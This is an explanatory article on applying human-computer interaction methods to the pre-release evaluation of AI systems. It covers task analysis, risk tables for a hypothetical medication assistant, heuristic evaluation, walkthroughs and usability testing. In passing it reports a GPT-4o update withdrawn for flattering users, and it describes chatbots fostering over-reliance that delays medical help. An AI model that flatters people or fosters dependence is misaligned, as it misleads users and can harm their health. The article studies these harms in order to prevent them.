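# Human-computer interaction methods in pre-release evaluation of AI systems

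## Why AI systems are tested with people before release

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's interest group for the field, defined it in 1992 as the discipline that deals with the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive systems for human use (quoted in the University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?*). HCI researchers have decades of practice in evaluation. They watch people attempt tasks on a prototype, interview them, time them, count errors and run controlled experiments.

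Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI system, or an update to it, before it reaches general users. Developers typically score the model on sets of questions and ask testers to attack it, and neither method requires ordinary users to take part. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators adopt the established design process from human-computer interaction, which includes testing with representative users doing realistic tasks, instead of inventing a new one for AI.

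One reason to test AI systems with people before release is that much of the harm seems to occur when people interact with them. Drawing on earlier work on real-world incidents, *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025) reports that 69% of AI harms arose in the interaction between people and AI, while less than a tenth of safety evaluations dealt with that interaction. The 69% is rough because incident collections include only what somebody noticed and recorded, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the figure is off by a good deal.

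### Basic terms

A model is the trained network. The system that people use combines the model with an interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. The same model can be used in both a coding assistant and a companion app, and a finding about the model alone may not hold for either.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score a model without a user taking part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a student sitting an exam. In red teaming, testers try to make a system behave badly, for instance by getting past a safeguard to information the system should withhold. CSET warns that the term now covers several different practices, so a reader learns little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a model unless the company also says who the testers were and what they tried.

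Part 11 of the international standard ISO 9241, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines usability as the extent to which specified users can use a system to achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve those goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources users need to achieve them, such as time, effort and money. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

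The word "specified" is important in this definition because ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. A chatbot therefore has usability only for particular users, goals and contexts, such as pensioners filling in a tax form on a phone. ISO lists avoidance of harm as a separate outcome. This separation is necessary because a user can reach a goal quickly, be satisfied and still have acted on bad advice.

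In a user study, researchers recruit people to use the system and record what they do, say or produce. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of real users and compares how the groups behave. SIGCHI's *HCI keyResources* (2017), a reading list, recommends these online experiments as a way to learn about actual users instead of relying on the highest-paid person in the organization. A/B tests come late in the process because they expose part of the public to the new version. Their results also depend on what the company chooses to compare. Users in A/B tests liked the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the company later withdrew it because the model flattered people.

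### Static and interactive evaluation

When evaluators score a benchmark, they use fixed inputs and judge each response in isolation. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this static evaluation. Interactive evaluation follows an exchange over several turns or occasions, and examines both how the system's behaviour develops and what happens to the user.

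The distinction between static and interactive evaluation does not depend on whether a human does the judging. People who each grade single answers are still performing a static evaluation. An automated test with a simulated user (a language model instructed to play a human) can count as interactive if it captures the back-and-forth and researchers have validated the effects on real users.

Suppose a man who has slept badly for weeks begins writing to a chatbot every night. The replies are kind. They suggest less coffee, agree that his job sounds exhausting and invite him to come back whenever he likes. A rater who saw only one of these replies would rightly pass it. Two months later he has told nobody else, and he has put off seeing a doctor who would have recognised depression. The damage came from the replies as a whole and from the help they replaced. This is an interaction harm, meaning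 harm that comes from the exchange between user and system, often over time. Ibrahim and colleagues list a similar case, in which a user over-relies on an empathetic model for mental health support and delays professional help.

Red teaming would probably not have caught it either. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish users who set out to harm others, users who are harmed themselves, and users who unintentionally harm a third party, such as a manager who trusts a biased judgement and turns down the wrong applicant. Safety evaluations that involve people or several turns are often red teaming exercises, which assume a user with malicious intent, and neither the sleepless man nor the manager has any.

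### What static tests leave out

Ibrahim and colleagues find three gaps in static tests, the most obvious being that they cover only single turns. A slight bias that hardly matters in one answer can shape a recruiter's decisions after a hundred. Attachment grows over the course of a relationship, so it cannot show in one reply. Some behaviour also takes time to appear. In one set of multi-turn tests, models began to express humanlike desires only after a few turns.

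Another gap is the assumption of a universal user. Researchers or online crowdworkers write most test prompts, and scores on those prompts are treated as representative of all users. Real users differ in expertise, background and state of mind, and they use systems differently. Models' responses also vary with who the user appears to be, which an average score over standard prompts can hide. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one study in which models' refusals of dangerous requests varied with the user's apparent identity, and another that found more toxicity toward African American English than toward Standard American English.

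The last gap concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A static test can show what a model is able to produce, but not how that output affects a reader. An evaluator may correctly label a passage as manipulative and still not know whether it would change anyone's decision. To find out, researchers have to measure people's beliefs and feelings, their actions during and after use, and the quality of what they make with the system. The gap can exist without manipulation too. In an Oxford trial of medical advice, accuracy fell once members of the public had to work with the models.

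Ibrahim and colleagues base this argument on other people's studies, not on an experiment of their own, and they do not estimate how much harm static tests miss. They do establish that such tests cannot measure certain harms, however many questions an evaluator adds.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that static tests are enough when the content itself is the harm, as with hateful or illegal material. Once an evaluator has classified the content, a user study would add little. Static tests are also easy to repeat, since every model gets the same questions. Studies with people introduce variables that nobody can fully standardize, and CSET lists the testers' expertise, their mood on the day and how well they work together among them.

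Cost also limits testing with people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. One had fully developed a proposal for a $300,000 study of human-AI interaction but could not run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. These are two people's estimates for different kinds of project, but researchers in the field would expect studies with people to cost more. A third interviewee said that developers update models too often for researchers to test every version with participants.

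The advantages of automated tests have limits. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, note that running HELM, a large benchmark suite, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and required 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Repeatability suffers when the test questions were in a model's training data, or when its developer has tuned it to the test. Guidance on automated testing is also new. NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requests comments on a draft by March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, followed with its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language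 Models* (2026).

The most promising way to reduce the cost of testing with people is to base cheaper tests on the results. Once an experiment with people has linked a pattern in a model's language to a change in what users believe or do, evaluators can check single responses for that pattern as often as they like. Ibrahim and colleagues point to recent work of this sort. This approach works only as long as the link holds, and a link measured on one model and one group of users may not hold for others.

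### The three-layer framework and its successors

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, published in October 2023 by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made an influential case for safety tests that go beyond the model, before Ibrahim and colleagues wrote. It proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the model's outputs, training data and other technical parts in isolation. The human interaction layer covers whether the system works for the people who use it, for whom it works less well, and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

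Misinformation is one example of why AI systems are tested with people. A benchmark can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but finding out whether anyone believes the errors takes a study of people, because belief depends on who is reading, in what setting and with what warning label. Whether false beliefs then damage public trust depends on other factors, such as whether there are institutions that check facts.

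Weidinger and colleagues took this reasoning from safety engineering. Safety engineers once assessed how each component could fail and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. This worked for hazardous materials in constrained settings but not for complex systems where software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause accidents even when each part works as designed. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once rather than in sequence. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues held that evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants, and regarded simulation as too immature to support responsible decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues later allowed simulation if real users have confirmed the results.

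Since then, researchers have used the framework mainly to measure what safety evaluations cover. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used it to sort more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. They found that most were at the capability layer and called the shortage at the other layers a "context gap". Weidinger and colleagues (2025) reported that under 6% of the evaluations in that review considered human-AI interaction and under 10% considered wider context. The review covered English-language publications and stopped three years ago, so these figures describe the starting point rather than current practice. Rauh and colleagues also concluded that closing the gap needs no new science, because HCI and the social sciences already have suitable methods.

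Other researchers have applied the framework to narrower questions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) builds on it to compare safety scores that ignore the user with scores for specific user profiles, directly challenging the idea of a universal user. The 2025 paper by Weidinger and colleagues adds feedback from use to testing. For example, if monitoring after release shows that people misunderstand and misapply working code, evaluators can add a readability test to the next pre-release evaluation.

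Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 researchers in 2026 and found, across the disciplines they compared, that people valued studies with human participants more than they carried them out. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, ahead of money and access to participants. Researchers with a technical background had a weaker preference for human methods than those trained in sociotechnical work, partly because they were unfamiliar with them and partly because they doubted, with some reason, that existing trials measure what they are meant to measure. Most respondents were academics, many of them recruited through one conference, so the survey is poor evidence about the company teams that prepare releases. Bo and colleagues also warn those teams against "human-washing", their term for including a few participants for the sake of appearance.

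### Questions and methods

CSET sorts safety evaluations by two questions, "is the model capable?" and "is the model useful?" The second is about what a person can do with the model. Reviewers need to answer both before release, and they also need to check for design faults, misplaced trust and effects that develop slowly. No single method covers all of these.

| Question in a release review | Method | What the method leaves open |
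|---|---|---|
| Can the model produce a given kind of output, and how accurately? | Benchmark | Whether users understand the output or act on it |
| Can a determined person get past the safeguards? | Red teaming | What happens to users who mean no harm |
| What will users try to do, and where could it go wrong? | Task analysis, which breaks a user's goal into steps, decisions and needed information | Whether real users behave as the analysts expect |
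| Does the design have faults that a specialist can spot? | Expert inspection | Faults that only users run into |
| Can the intended users reach their goals, and at what cost in time and effort? | Usability test | How common a problem is, if the group is small |
| Do users accept wrong output or reject right output? | Experiment with outputs that the researchers know to be right or wrong | Whether people act the same way when their own money or health is at stake |
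| Does access to the system change what people can do, for good or ill? | Randomized trial with a control group that does the same task without the system; for dangerous tasks, a human uplift study | Whether the result holds for other people, settings and later models |
| Does repeated use change beliefs, mood or dependence? | Study that follows the same users over weeks or months | Effects slower than the study |
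| What happens in exchanges too rare or too risky to stage with volunteers? | Analysis of past conversations; simulated users | What caused the patterns in the conversations; whether simulated users resemble real ones |
| Which of two versions works better for real users? | A/B test | Harms that users do not notice, or that outlast the test |
| What follows when very many people use the system? | Pilot study, staged release, forecast | Effects that appear only at full scale |

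## Working out what users will do and what could go wrong

A test with people can find problems only in the tasks it includes, so before recruiting anyone, evaluators have to work out what users will try to do with a system and where a mistake could hurt somebody. Most of the methods for this come from work on office software, industrial plants and medical devices.

### Watching people work

Asking people what they do works badly on its own. *Principles of Contextual Inquiry* (1997), a chapter by Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt, describes researchers asking a secretary how she started her day. She guessed that she just came in, checked her messages and got started. She had just arrived, so they asked her to carry on as usual. She looked for anything her boss had left on her chair, checked the answering machine while the computer started, looked for urgent faxes, made coffee, and read the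 counter on the copier because it was the first of the month. These steps followed a clear order of priorities, but she had never thought of them as a routine.

In contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people at their workplace and asks about what they are doing as they do it, much as an apprentice learns from a craftsman. When a user generalizes ("we usually get reports by email"), the researcher asks to see one of the reports. The researcher also offers interpretations for the user to correct, and keeps to a focus chosen beforehand. Watching can overturn a user's explanation. One man told Beyer and Holtzblatt that he never used a manual's index because the answer was never in it. When they watched him look something up, they saw that he searched for words from his job, while the index listed parts of the system. Chatbot users have a similar problem when they don't know the word for what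 they need to describe, as when a patient knows his diuretics only as "the water tablets".

If the product does not exist yet, researchers can watch people use a similar one, as FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, recommends in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). For an AI assistant, the similar product might be an older chatbot, a search engine or a telephone advice line. Visiting people to observe them is slow, and some of the uses that worry evaluators most happen in private, at home late at night. Individual interviews can reveal some of these uses because people will discuss things there that they would not raise in a group.

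### Google's eye-screening system in Thai clinics

An early field study of medical AI shows what such visits can add to a good accuracy score. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Google had a deep learning system for detecting the disease in eye photographs. Algorithms of this kind had already scored above 90% on both sensitivity (the share of diseased cases they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy cases they clear).

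*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined how nurses at 11 clinics used a deep learning system for eye screening. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited clinics in two provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, to observe screenings and interview the nurses. A concurrent study measured the system's performance with patients who had agreed to close observation and medical supervision.

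Lighting differed from clinic to clinic, and some photographs came out blurred or dark. If a flaw might hide something important, the system marked the image "ungradable", and under the original protocol the patient was automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. Clinicians sometimes disagreed with the system about image quality, which frustrated them. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the protocol as a result, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients needless travel, missed work and worry.

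The laboratory score did not reflect that when a model declines to grade a poor photograph in a clinic, the patient may have to make an unnecessary journey. In tests on stored photographs, declining seems prudent. The grading itself seems to have remained accurate in clinical use. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study within Thailand's national screening programme, the system reached 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, with regional specialists checking every image. The programme referred 31.5% of those patients, for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

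Google's own staff ran the clinic study, and observation and interviews at 11 sites cannot show how often each problem occurs elsewhere. But they were enough to find and fix a fault in the procedure before wide deployment. The visits also showed that nurses could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

### Breaking a goal into steps

Evaluators next turn what they have seen into a task analysis. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes one form, which Annett and his colleagues developed in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The analyst starts with the goal because people reach the same goal in different ways, and a list of actions alone can mislead. The analyst then breaks the goal into subgoals, each with a condition that triggers it, an action, and feedback that shows when it is complete. A plan specifies whether the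 person follows a fixed sequence, makes a choice ("if the medicine is out of date, stop"), or does several things at once.

Conversations with AI give users weak feedback about whether they have met their goal. A person hammering a nail can see when it is flush with the wood, but a person who asks a chatbot about a dose gets a fluent reply whether or not it is right, and may have no sign that they still lack the correct answer.

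Analysts could keep splitting steps forever, so Annett has them stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the resulting loss is acceptably low. Suppose one user in 20 mistypes the name of a drug and loses a minute correcting it. The expected loss is three seconds per use, and the analyst can leave that step alone. If one user in 500 forgets to mention a blood thinner and spends a week in hospital as a result, the expected loss is about 20 minutes per use, and the step needs a closer look. These figures are invented, but Annett concedes that analysts who lack data may also have to estimate both quantities.

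The FDA gives an example of a task analysis for a hand-held blood glucose meter. The user inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. Even a perfectly accurate meter does not prevent errors in the last two steps. Most of the user's work with an AI assistant is also interpreting and deciding, so a list of visible actions leaves most of it out.

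Cognitive task analysis records the judgments behind people's actions and the cues they use to make those judgments. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes a quick version developed for people who design training courses for the US Navy. The interviewer asks an expert to divide a task into three to six steps and to say which of them take skill. In a "knowledge audit", the interviewer then asks what the expert noticed in real incidents, what strategy worked and what a novice would have got wrong. Next, the expert talks through a simulated case. Finally, the interviewer enters the results in a table that lists each hard judgment with its cues and likely errors.

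For a medication assistant, the natural experts to consult are pharmacists. One might explain that she asks more questions when a customer hesitates over a name or is clearly buying the medicine for someone else. The assistant cannot see the customer, so its designers must decide what it should ask instead. This use of the method is an extrapolation. Militello and colleagues found that graduate students could learn the method and use it to produce accurate training materials, but left its use in interface design to future research.

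### From possible errors to test scenarios

Makers of medical products bring this material together in a use-related risk analysis, a table that lists every task, what could go wrong in it, how bad the result would be, what the maker has done about it and how the maker will check that the remedy works. Regulators may ask to see it. FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft guidance, asks for "knowledge tasks" as well as physical ones. Knowledge tasks require the user to understand information, and evaluators usually test them with questions because there is little to observe.

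Teams commonly look for possible errors in two ways. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through the steps one by one and ask how each could fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard, such as an overdose, and work backwards to the actions that could produce it. Teams can also find errors that people have already made with similar products by checking complaint files and incident databases and by asking trainers and sales staff.

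For each error, the analysts consider the harm from making it once and from making it repeatedly, then mark the task as critical or not. In FDA's example of an injector pen, pulling off the cap is not critical, because a user who fails at first gets the medicine slightly late, which does no harm. Holding the button for the required ten seconds is critical, because a user who lets go early gets too small a dose. The threshold depends on the product. For drugs combined with a device, any harm counts, including compromised medical care. For medical devices, the harm must be serious, according to Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*.

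Unlike Annett's stopping rule, this classification ignores probability. That seems wise for a new AI system, because nobody knows how often users will make an error until they have tried the system. It also keeps a deadly error in the test plan even if the error is thought to be rare. In a system with ten million conversations a day, an error that occurs in one of every 100,000 will occur a hundred times a day.

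The maker then chooses a remedy. FDA expects a safer design first where feasible, then protective features, and only then warnings or training. For a medication assistant, a safer design is one that always asks about other medicines before suggesting a dose. A filter that blocks any dose above the daily maximum is a protective feature. A line telling users to consult a doctor is a warning, the weakest of the three because it depends on the user to read and act on it.

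In the format that Fiala and Maiorana present, the last column of the table links each risk control to a scenario in a simulated-use test or to a knowledge question. Participants must attempt every critical task in the final test, and observers must watch for errors that are missing from the table. FDA insists on this because even careful analysts often fail to anticipate use errors.

Evaluators have to update the table when the product changes. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of software that finds lesions in the gut. If its maker improves the detection algorithm without changing the user interface, the maker can send the regulator a short summary with no new test data. This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its replies are a large part of its interface. A new model's replies may include fewer questions or put warnings in a different place, so evaluators would have to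 revisit the analysis even if the rest of the screen stayed the same.

### An example: questions about medication

The following table applies this format to an imaginary assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines. The errors and scenarios are illustrative. Participants in such a test would say or write down what they would do, without taking any medicine.

| Step | Information needed | Possible error by user or system | Harm | Scenario to test |
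|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to ask the assistant at all | Signs that call for emergency help | User asks about a normal dose after someone has taken too much; system answers the question and misses the emergency | Late treatment; possibly fatal | A parent asks how much of a painkiller is safe and mentions in passing that a toddler got into the packet |
| Name the medicine | Name, strength and form | User leaves out the strength; system assumes the most common one | Wrong dose; moderate to severe | Participant receives a box of an unusual strength and asks how many tablets to take |
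| Describe the patient | Age, weight, pregnancy, illnesses, other medicines | User does not mention a blood thinner; system does not ask | Internal bleeding; severe | Participant receives a bag of medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin, and asks about ibuprofen for back pain |
| Understand the answer | Dose, interval, daily maximum, ingredients to avoid | User overlooks the maximum; system puts it at the end of a long reply | Liver damage from too much paracetamol, especially over several days; severe | Participant plans the next 24 hours with paracetamol tablets and a cold remedy that also contains it |
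| Decide whether to follow it | Package leaflet or a pharmacist's advice | System gives a wrong dose with confidence; user follows it although the leaflet disagrees | Depends on the drug; up to severe | Researchers plant a wrong dose and leave the leaflet within reach |
| Return with another question | What the user has taken, and when | User asks about a forgotten tablet without saying that it is a weekly medicine; system gives advice for a daily one | Poisoning with a drug such as methotrexate; severe | In a second session, participant has missed a weekly dose and asks what to do |

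Every step in the table would count as critical, so the label does not help evaluators with a limited budget choose among them. They could begin with errors that the user is unlikely to notice. For example, a user may notice a wrong strength when looking at the box again, but would have no such reminder of a forgotten blood thinner.

### Tracing the path from model to user

Once researchers have a scenario, they need to decide what to vary and what to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend first drawing the causal path from the model's properties to its observable behaviour, then to the exchange with the user, and finally to what the user believes, decides and does.

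In the warfarin scenario, the path to harm might begin with training that favours direct answers. The assistant gives a dose of ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. The user assumes that a careful adviser would have asked about them if they mattered, so doesn't mention the warfarin and takes both. Each step is a guess that researchers can test. They could give some participants a version that asks about other medicines and others a version that does not, then count how many mention the warfarin and record what each participant would take. If people mention it, receive a warning and still choose ibuprofen, the problem occurs at a later step, perhaps in the wording of the warning.

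Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using questionnaires to measure users' beliefs and feelings. To measure behaviour, researchers can count queries or time the gaps between them during the session, then check afterwards whether the user follows the advice. Measuring both is useful because a participant may feel well informed and still plan a dangerous dose.

The path may also start before the model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies the case as a crisis and passes on an intervention plan. The language model writes a reply to match, and a moment of stress becomes a formal report. An evaluator who tested only the model would see a suitable response to a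 crisis and have no reason to suspect the classifier. For a medication assistant, the equivalent might be an outdated list of prescriptions that the system retrieves before the model receives the question.

### Checking for missing uses

Apart from the toddler, everyone at risk in the medication table is the person asking. Evaluators can look for such gaps with two sets of categories from Ibrahim and colleagues. One is their three harm scenarios (misuse, harm to the user and accidental harm to a third party). The other contains five modes of interaction, which differ in how the user and the model divide the work:

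- Collaborative: they work on the same thing together, as when a carer and the assistant draft and revise a weekly medication plan.
- Directive: the user hands over a whole task, such as reordering a prescription.
- Assistive: the user stays in charge and the model helps, for instance by suggesting corrections to a patient's own list of medicines.
- Cooperative: each makes a separate contribution to a shared goal. The model charts blood pressure readings and a nurse writes the summary.
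- Explorative: the user has no particular task and wants, say, to talk about living with an illness.

Combining the two sets gives fifteen cells, and the medication table fills only a few of them. It omits the daughter who relies on the assistant to fill her father's pillbox, the automatic reorder of a drug the doctor has stopped, and the user who wants to sedate somebody in secret. Evaluators may decide that some cells need no test, but they should be able to explain why.

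The categories are a rough checklist. Collaborative and cooperative use are hard to tell apart, and one conversation can pass through several modes. Ibrahim and colleagues derived the modes from observed uses and earlier literature, and did not test whether evaluators who use them find more problems.

### Systems without a fixed task list

Task analysis works best for products with a known purpose. The FDA can ask for a comprehensive list of the tasks involved in using an injector pen because there are a limited number of them. A general-purpose chatbot may answer a question about warfarin, help write a eulogy and repair a spreadsheet, and its developer cannot list everything users will want from it. Evaluators therefore have to test a sample of tasks and leave the rest untested.

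Evaluators can choose test tasks using records of past conversations, which show what people ask in their own words. A large collection includes uses that no analyst would think of. Evaluators can sort the conversations by purpose and draw tasks from the most common groups. They also need to add rare but dangerous tasks, because a sample based on frequency alone will consist mostly of routine requests, such as help with emails and homework.

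Records from one group of users may not show how another group will behave. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that public collections such as WildChat and ShareGPT contain conversations from people who chose to take part, who may not be typical. The companies that run chatbots have much fuller records, but privacy and commercial interests limit what outsiders can see. Even a complete record usually ends when the user closes the window, so it rarely shows what the user did afterwards, such as whether they took a medication.

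Surveys can supply some of what is missing, including who the users are, what they were trying to achieve and what they did afterwards. They can also reach people who gave up on the system or never tried it. One project cited by Ibrahim and colleagues studied emotional well-being by pairing millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the same users over time. The same pairing could help evaluators choose tasks. Like the secretary's first reply, survey answers are incomplete, because people summarize, forget and leave out what seems too ordinary to mention. A reasonable compromise is to use surveys and records to decide which groups and uses to study, and then watch a few people from each group at work.

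All these sources describe existing systems. Users stop asking for things that an old model did badly, so the records understate what they will try once a new model can do those things. The system's own steps are also becoming harder to list. Neumann and Singh point out that AI agents may choose their tools while they work, and may even look for new ones, so an analyst who knows exactly what the user wants may still not know which steps the system will take.

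## Finding problems by expert inspection and small usability tests

Evaluators can look for faults in a design before they recruit any users, then find more by testing it with a handful of them. Both methods are cheap enough to repeat whenever the design changes. They are good at finding faults that many users will run into, but they often miss rare ones, including most of the unlikely but serious errors listed in a use-related risk analysis.

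### Heuristic evaluation

In a heuristic evaluation, several people separately compare an interface with a short list of design principles and write down every problem they see. They then combine their findings. In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) tested nine principles, including "speak the user's language" and "prevent errors". Guideline collections at the time had about a thousand rules, which intimidated developers.

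Their evaluators were computer science students and readers of a Danish computer magazine, not chosen for usability expertise. They judged an on-screen information service, a one-page design for a telephone directory and two services operated by pressing telephone keys. On average, a single evaluator found 51%, 38%, 26% and 20% of the known problems in the four systems. The two lowest figures were for the telephone services, where evaluators couldn't look back at a message after hearing it. Evaluators of voice assistants face the same difficulty, while those evaluating a text chat can reread the transcript on the screen.

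Weak evaluators sometimes found hard problems that strong ones had missed, so merging their lists helped a lot. When Nielsen and Molich combined individual reports at random, groups of five found about two thirds of the known problems, and groups larger than ten found few more. They recommended three to five evaluators, who should work alone at first because people who look together tend to notice the same things. But Nielsen and Molich compiled the list of known problems from their own judgment and the evaluators' reports, without a user test. Some of those problems might never bother a user, and the list may be incomplete.

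The evaluators are usually not users. 18F's *Heuristic evaluation*, a method card from a US government technology team, recommends using people who know evaluation methods. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) reports that specialists in both usability and the kind of product being evaluated found the most problems. For example, a usability specialist can see that a medication assistant puts the maximum daily dose at the end of a long reply, but it may take a pharmacist to see that the dose is wrong.

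### Microsoft's guidelines for AI

Some of the old principles are hard to apply to AI. Designers try to make software consistent, but an AI system may respond differently to the same input, and they try to prevent errors, which AI systems make routinely. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, therefore drew up 18 guidelines at Microsoft, here in shortened form:

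| When it applies | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1. Make clear what it can do. 2. Make clear how well it can do it. |
| During use | 3. Time its actions to suit the user's situation. 4. Show relevant information. 5. Match social norms. 6. Mitigate social biases. |
| When it is wrong | 7. Be easy to call up. 8. Be easy to dismiss. 9. Be easy to correct. 10. Ask, or do less, when unsure of the user's goal. 11. Explain why it did what it did. |
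| Over time | 12. Remember recent exchanges. 13. Learn from the user's behaviour. 14. Change cautiously. 15. Invite specific feedback. 16. Show how the user's actions will affect its later behaviour. 17. Offer overall settings. 18. Announce changes. |

The team began with 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers, and condensed them into 20 guidelines. Eleven team members then looked for examples of them in 13 products and features, and cut the list to 18. In the main study, 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners examined 20 popular products, such as navigation apps and voice assistants. They produced 785 usable judgments: 313 examples of a guideline applied, 277 of one violated, 89 neutral ratings and 106 statements that a guideline did not apply. The team reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and 11 experts who compared the versions preferred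 the new wording for all but one.

The procedure in the main study also works as an inspection. For each guideline, the evaluator decides whether it applies, finds an example, rates it from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied" and explains the rating. An evaluator inspecting the medication assistant might record under guideline 10 that it assumes the most common tablet strength instead of asking. Microsoft's web page for the set, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, also offers a workbook to help teams decide which guidelines to prioritize.

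This validation showed that practitioners understand the guidelines and can find examples of them in many products, but it did not measure whether products that follow them work better or harm fewer people. Some guidelines, such as the one on cautious change, are hard to judge in one sitting. On others, evaluators can disagree. One participant saw no social bias in a voice assistant, while another objected that its default female voice reinforced the stereotype of the female secretary. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a system could follow the guidelines on norms and bias and still seriously harm people's lives, and that high-risk fields may need their own guidelines.

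### Cognitive walkthrough

A heuristic evaluation covers the whole interface, while a cognitive walkthrough follows one task through it, focusing on whether a newcomer could work out what to do. A walkthrough needs only a specification, so a team can do one before building the product. In *The Streamlined Cognitive Walkthrough Method*, Spencer (2000) describes how he ran walkthroughs at Microsoft with the people responsible for a large programming tool.

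A usability specialist first describes the users, chooses a task and writes out the correct sequence of actions. The team then goes through the sequence together. In the original method, the team asks at each step whether users will try to achieve the right effect, notice the correct action, connect that action with the effect they want, and see afterwards that they are making progress. If the team cannot tell a believable story in answer to any of these questions, it has found a possible problem.

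Spencer's first attempt went badly because writing down obvious answers took too long, people began redesigning the product during the meeting, and some defended their own work. He merged the first three questions into one (will the user know what to do?) and kept a version of the fourth. He also banned designing, defending designs and debating cognitive theory during the session. The team no longer wrote anything about steps that seemed sound, but recorded possible learning problems, design ideas, missing functions and mistakes in the task analysis. Spencer concedes that asking fewer questions probably makes the evaluation coarser.

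A walkthrough could reveal, without any users, the problem in the medication example, where the user forgets to mention a blood thinner. If the screen shows only an empty text box, the team would struggle to explain how a user would know to mention warfarin. The second question would also be hard to answer, because a fluent reply looks like progress whether or not the user has left something out. But a chat has no single correct sequence of actions, so the team can only walk through the wordings it thinks of, and its members know the product too well to be sure what a new user would do.

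### Wizard-of-Oz tests

In a Wizard-of-Oz test, a participant uses what seems to be a working program while a hidden person supplies some or all of its replies. Kelley's *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984) is the source of the name and describes how he built a calendar program that accepted typed English.

Kelley first interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars. Participants then typed appointments into a terminal while he sat in another room and watched a copy of their screen. At first he simulated the entire program. He then used the messages he collected to write a simple language processor, and stepped in only when it made mistakes. Fifteen people took part in this stage, and after each session he added whatever the program had failed to understand. The first participant contributed 55 words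 to its dictionary and the second another 22, and after about ten sessions there was little left to add. Six new participants then used the program without his help. It handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly he counted.

The researcher saves the messages, notes every intervention, and interviews participants afterwards. This produces a record of what people ask for and how they phrase it. A team can now often get a similar record by giving an existing model a few instructions, but a hidden human is still useful for simulating functions that nobody has built yet, such as checking a patient's prescriptions before answering.

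People imitate AI imperfectly. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) points to slow replies and gaps in the hidden person's expertise. In a safety evaluation, an expert may be worse. A pharmacist playing the medication assistant would probably ask about other medicines out of habit, so the test would miss the error that worries the evaluators. Researchers can script errors, but realistic machine errors are hard to fake. Some researchers avoid deceiving participants by telling them about the hidden person in advance, and the Usability Body of Knowledge's *Wizard of Oz* expresses the hope that the others will tell them in the debriefing. After a test about medicines, researchers should correct any false advice before participants go home.

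### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud test, people similar to the intended users attempt set tasks and say what they are thinking as they go. A researcher watches without helping, prompts them when they fall silent, records the screen and their voices, and notes errors, hesitations and abandoned tasks. This produces a list of problems with evidence of what the user believed at the time. For example, a session log could show that a man accepted a dose the AI assistant suggested, and his commentary might reveal that he thought the assistant already knew about his other medicines.

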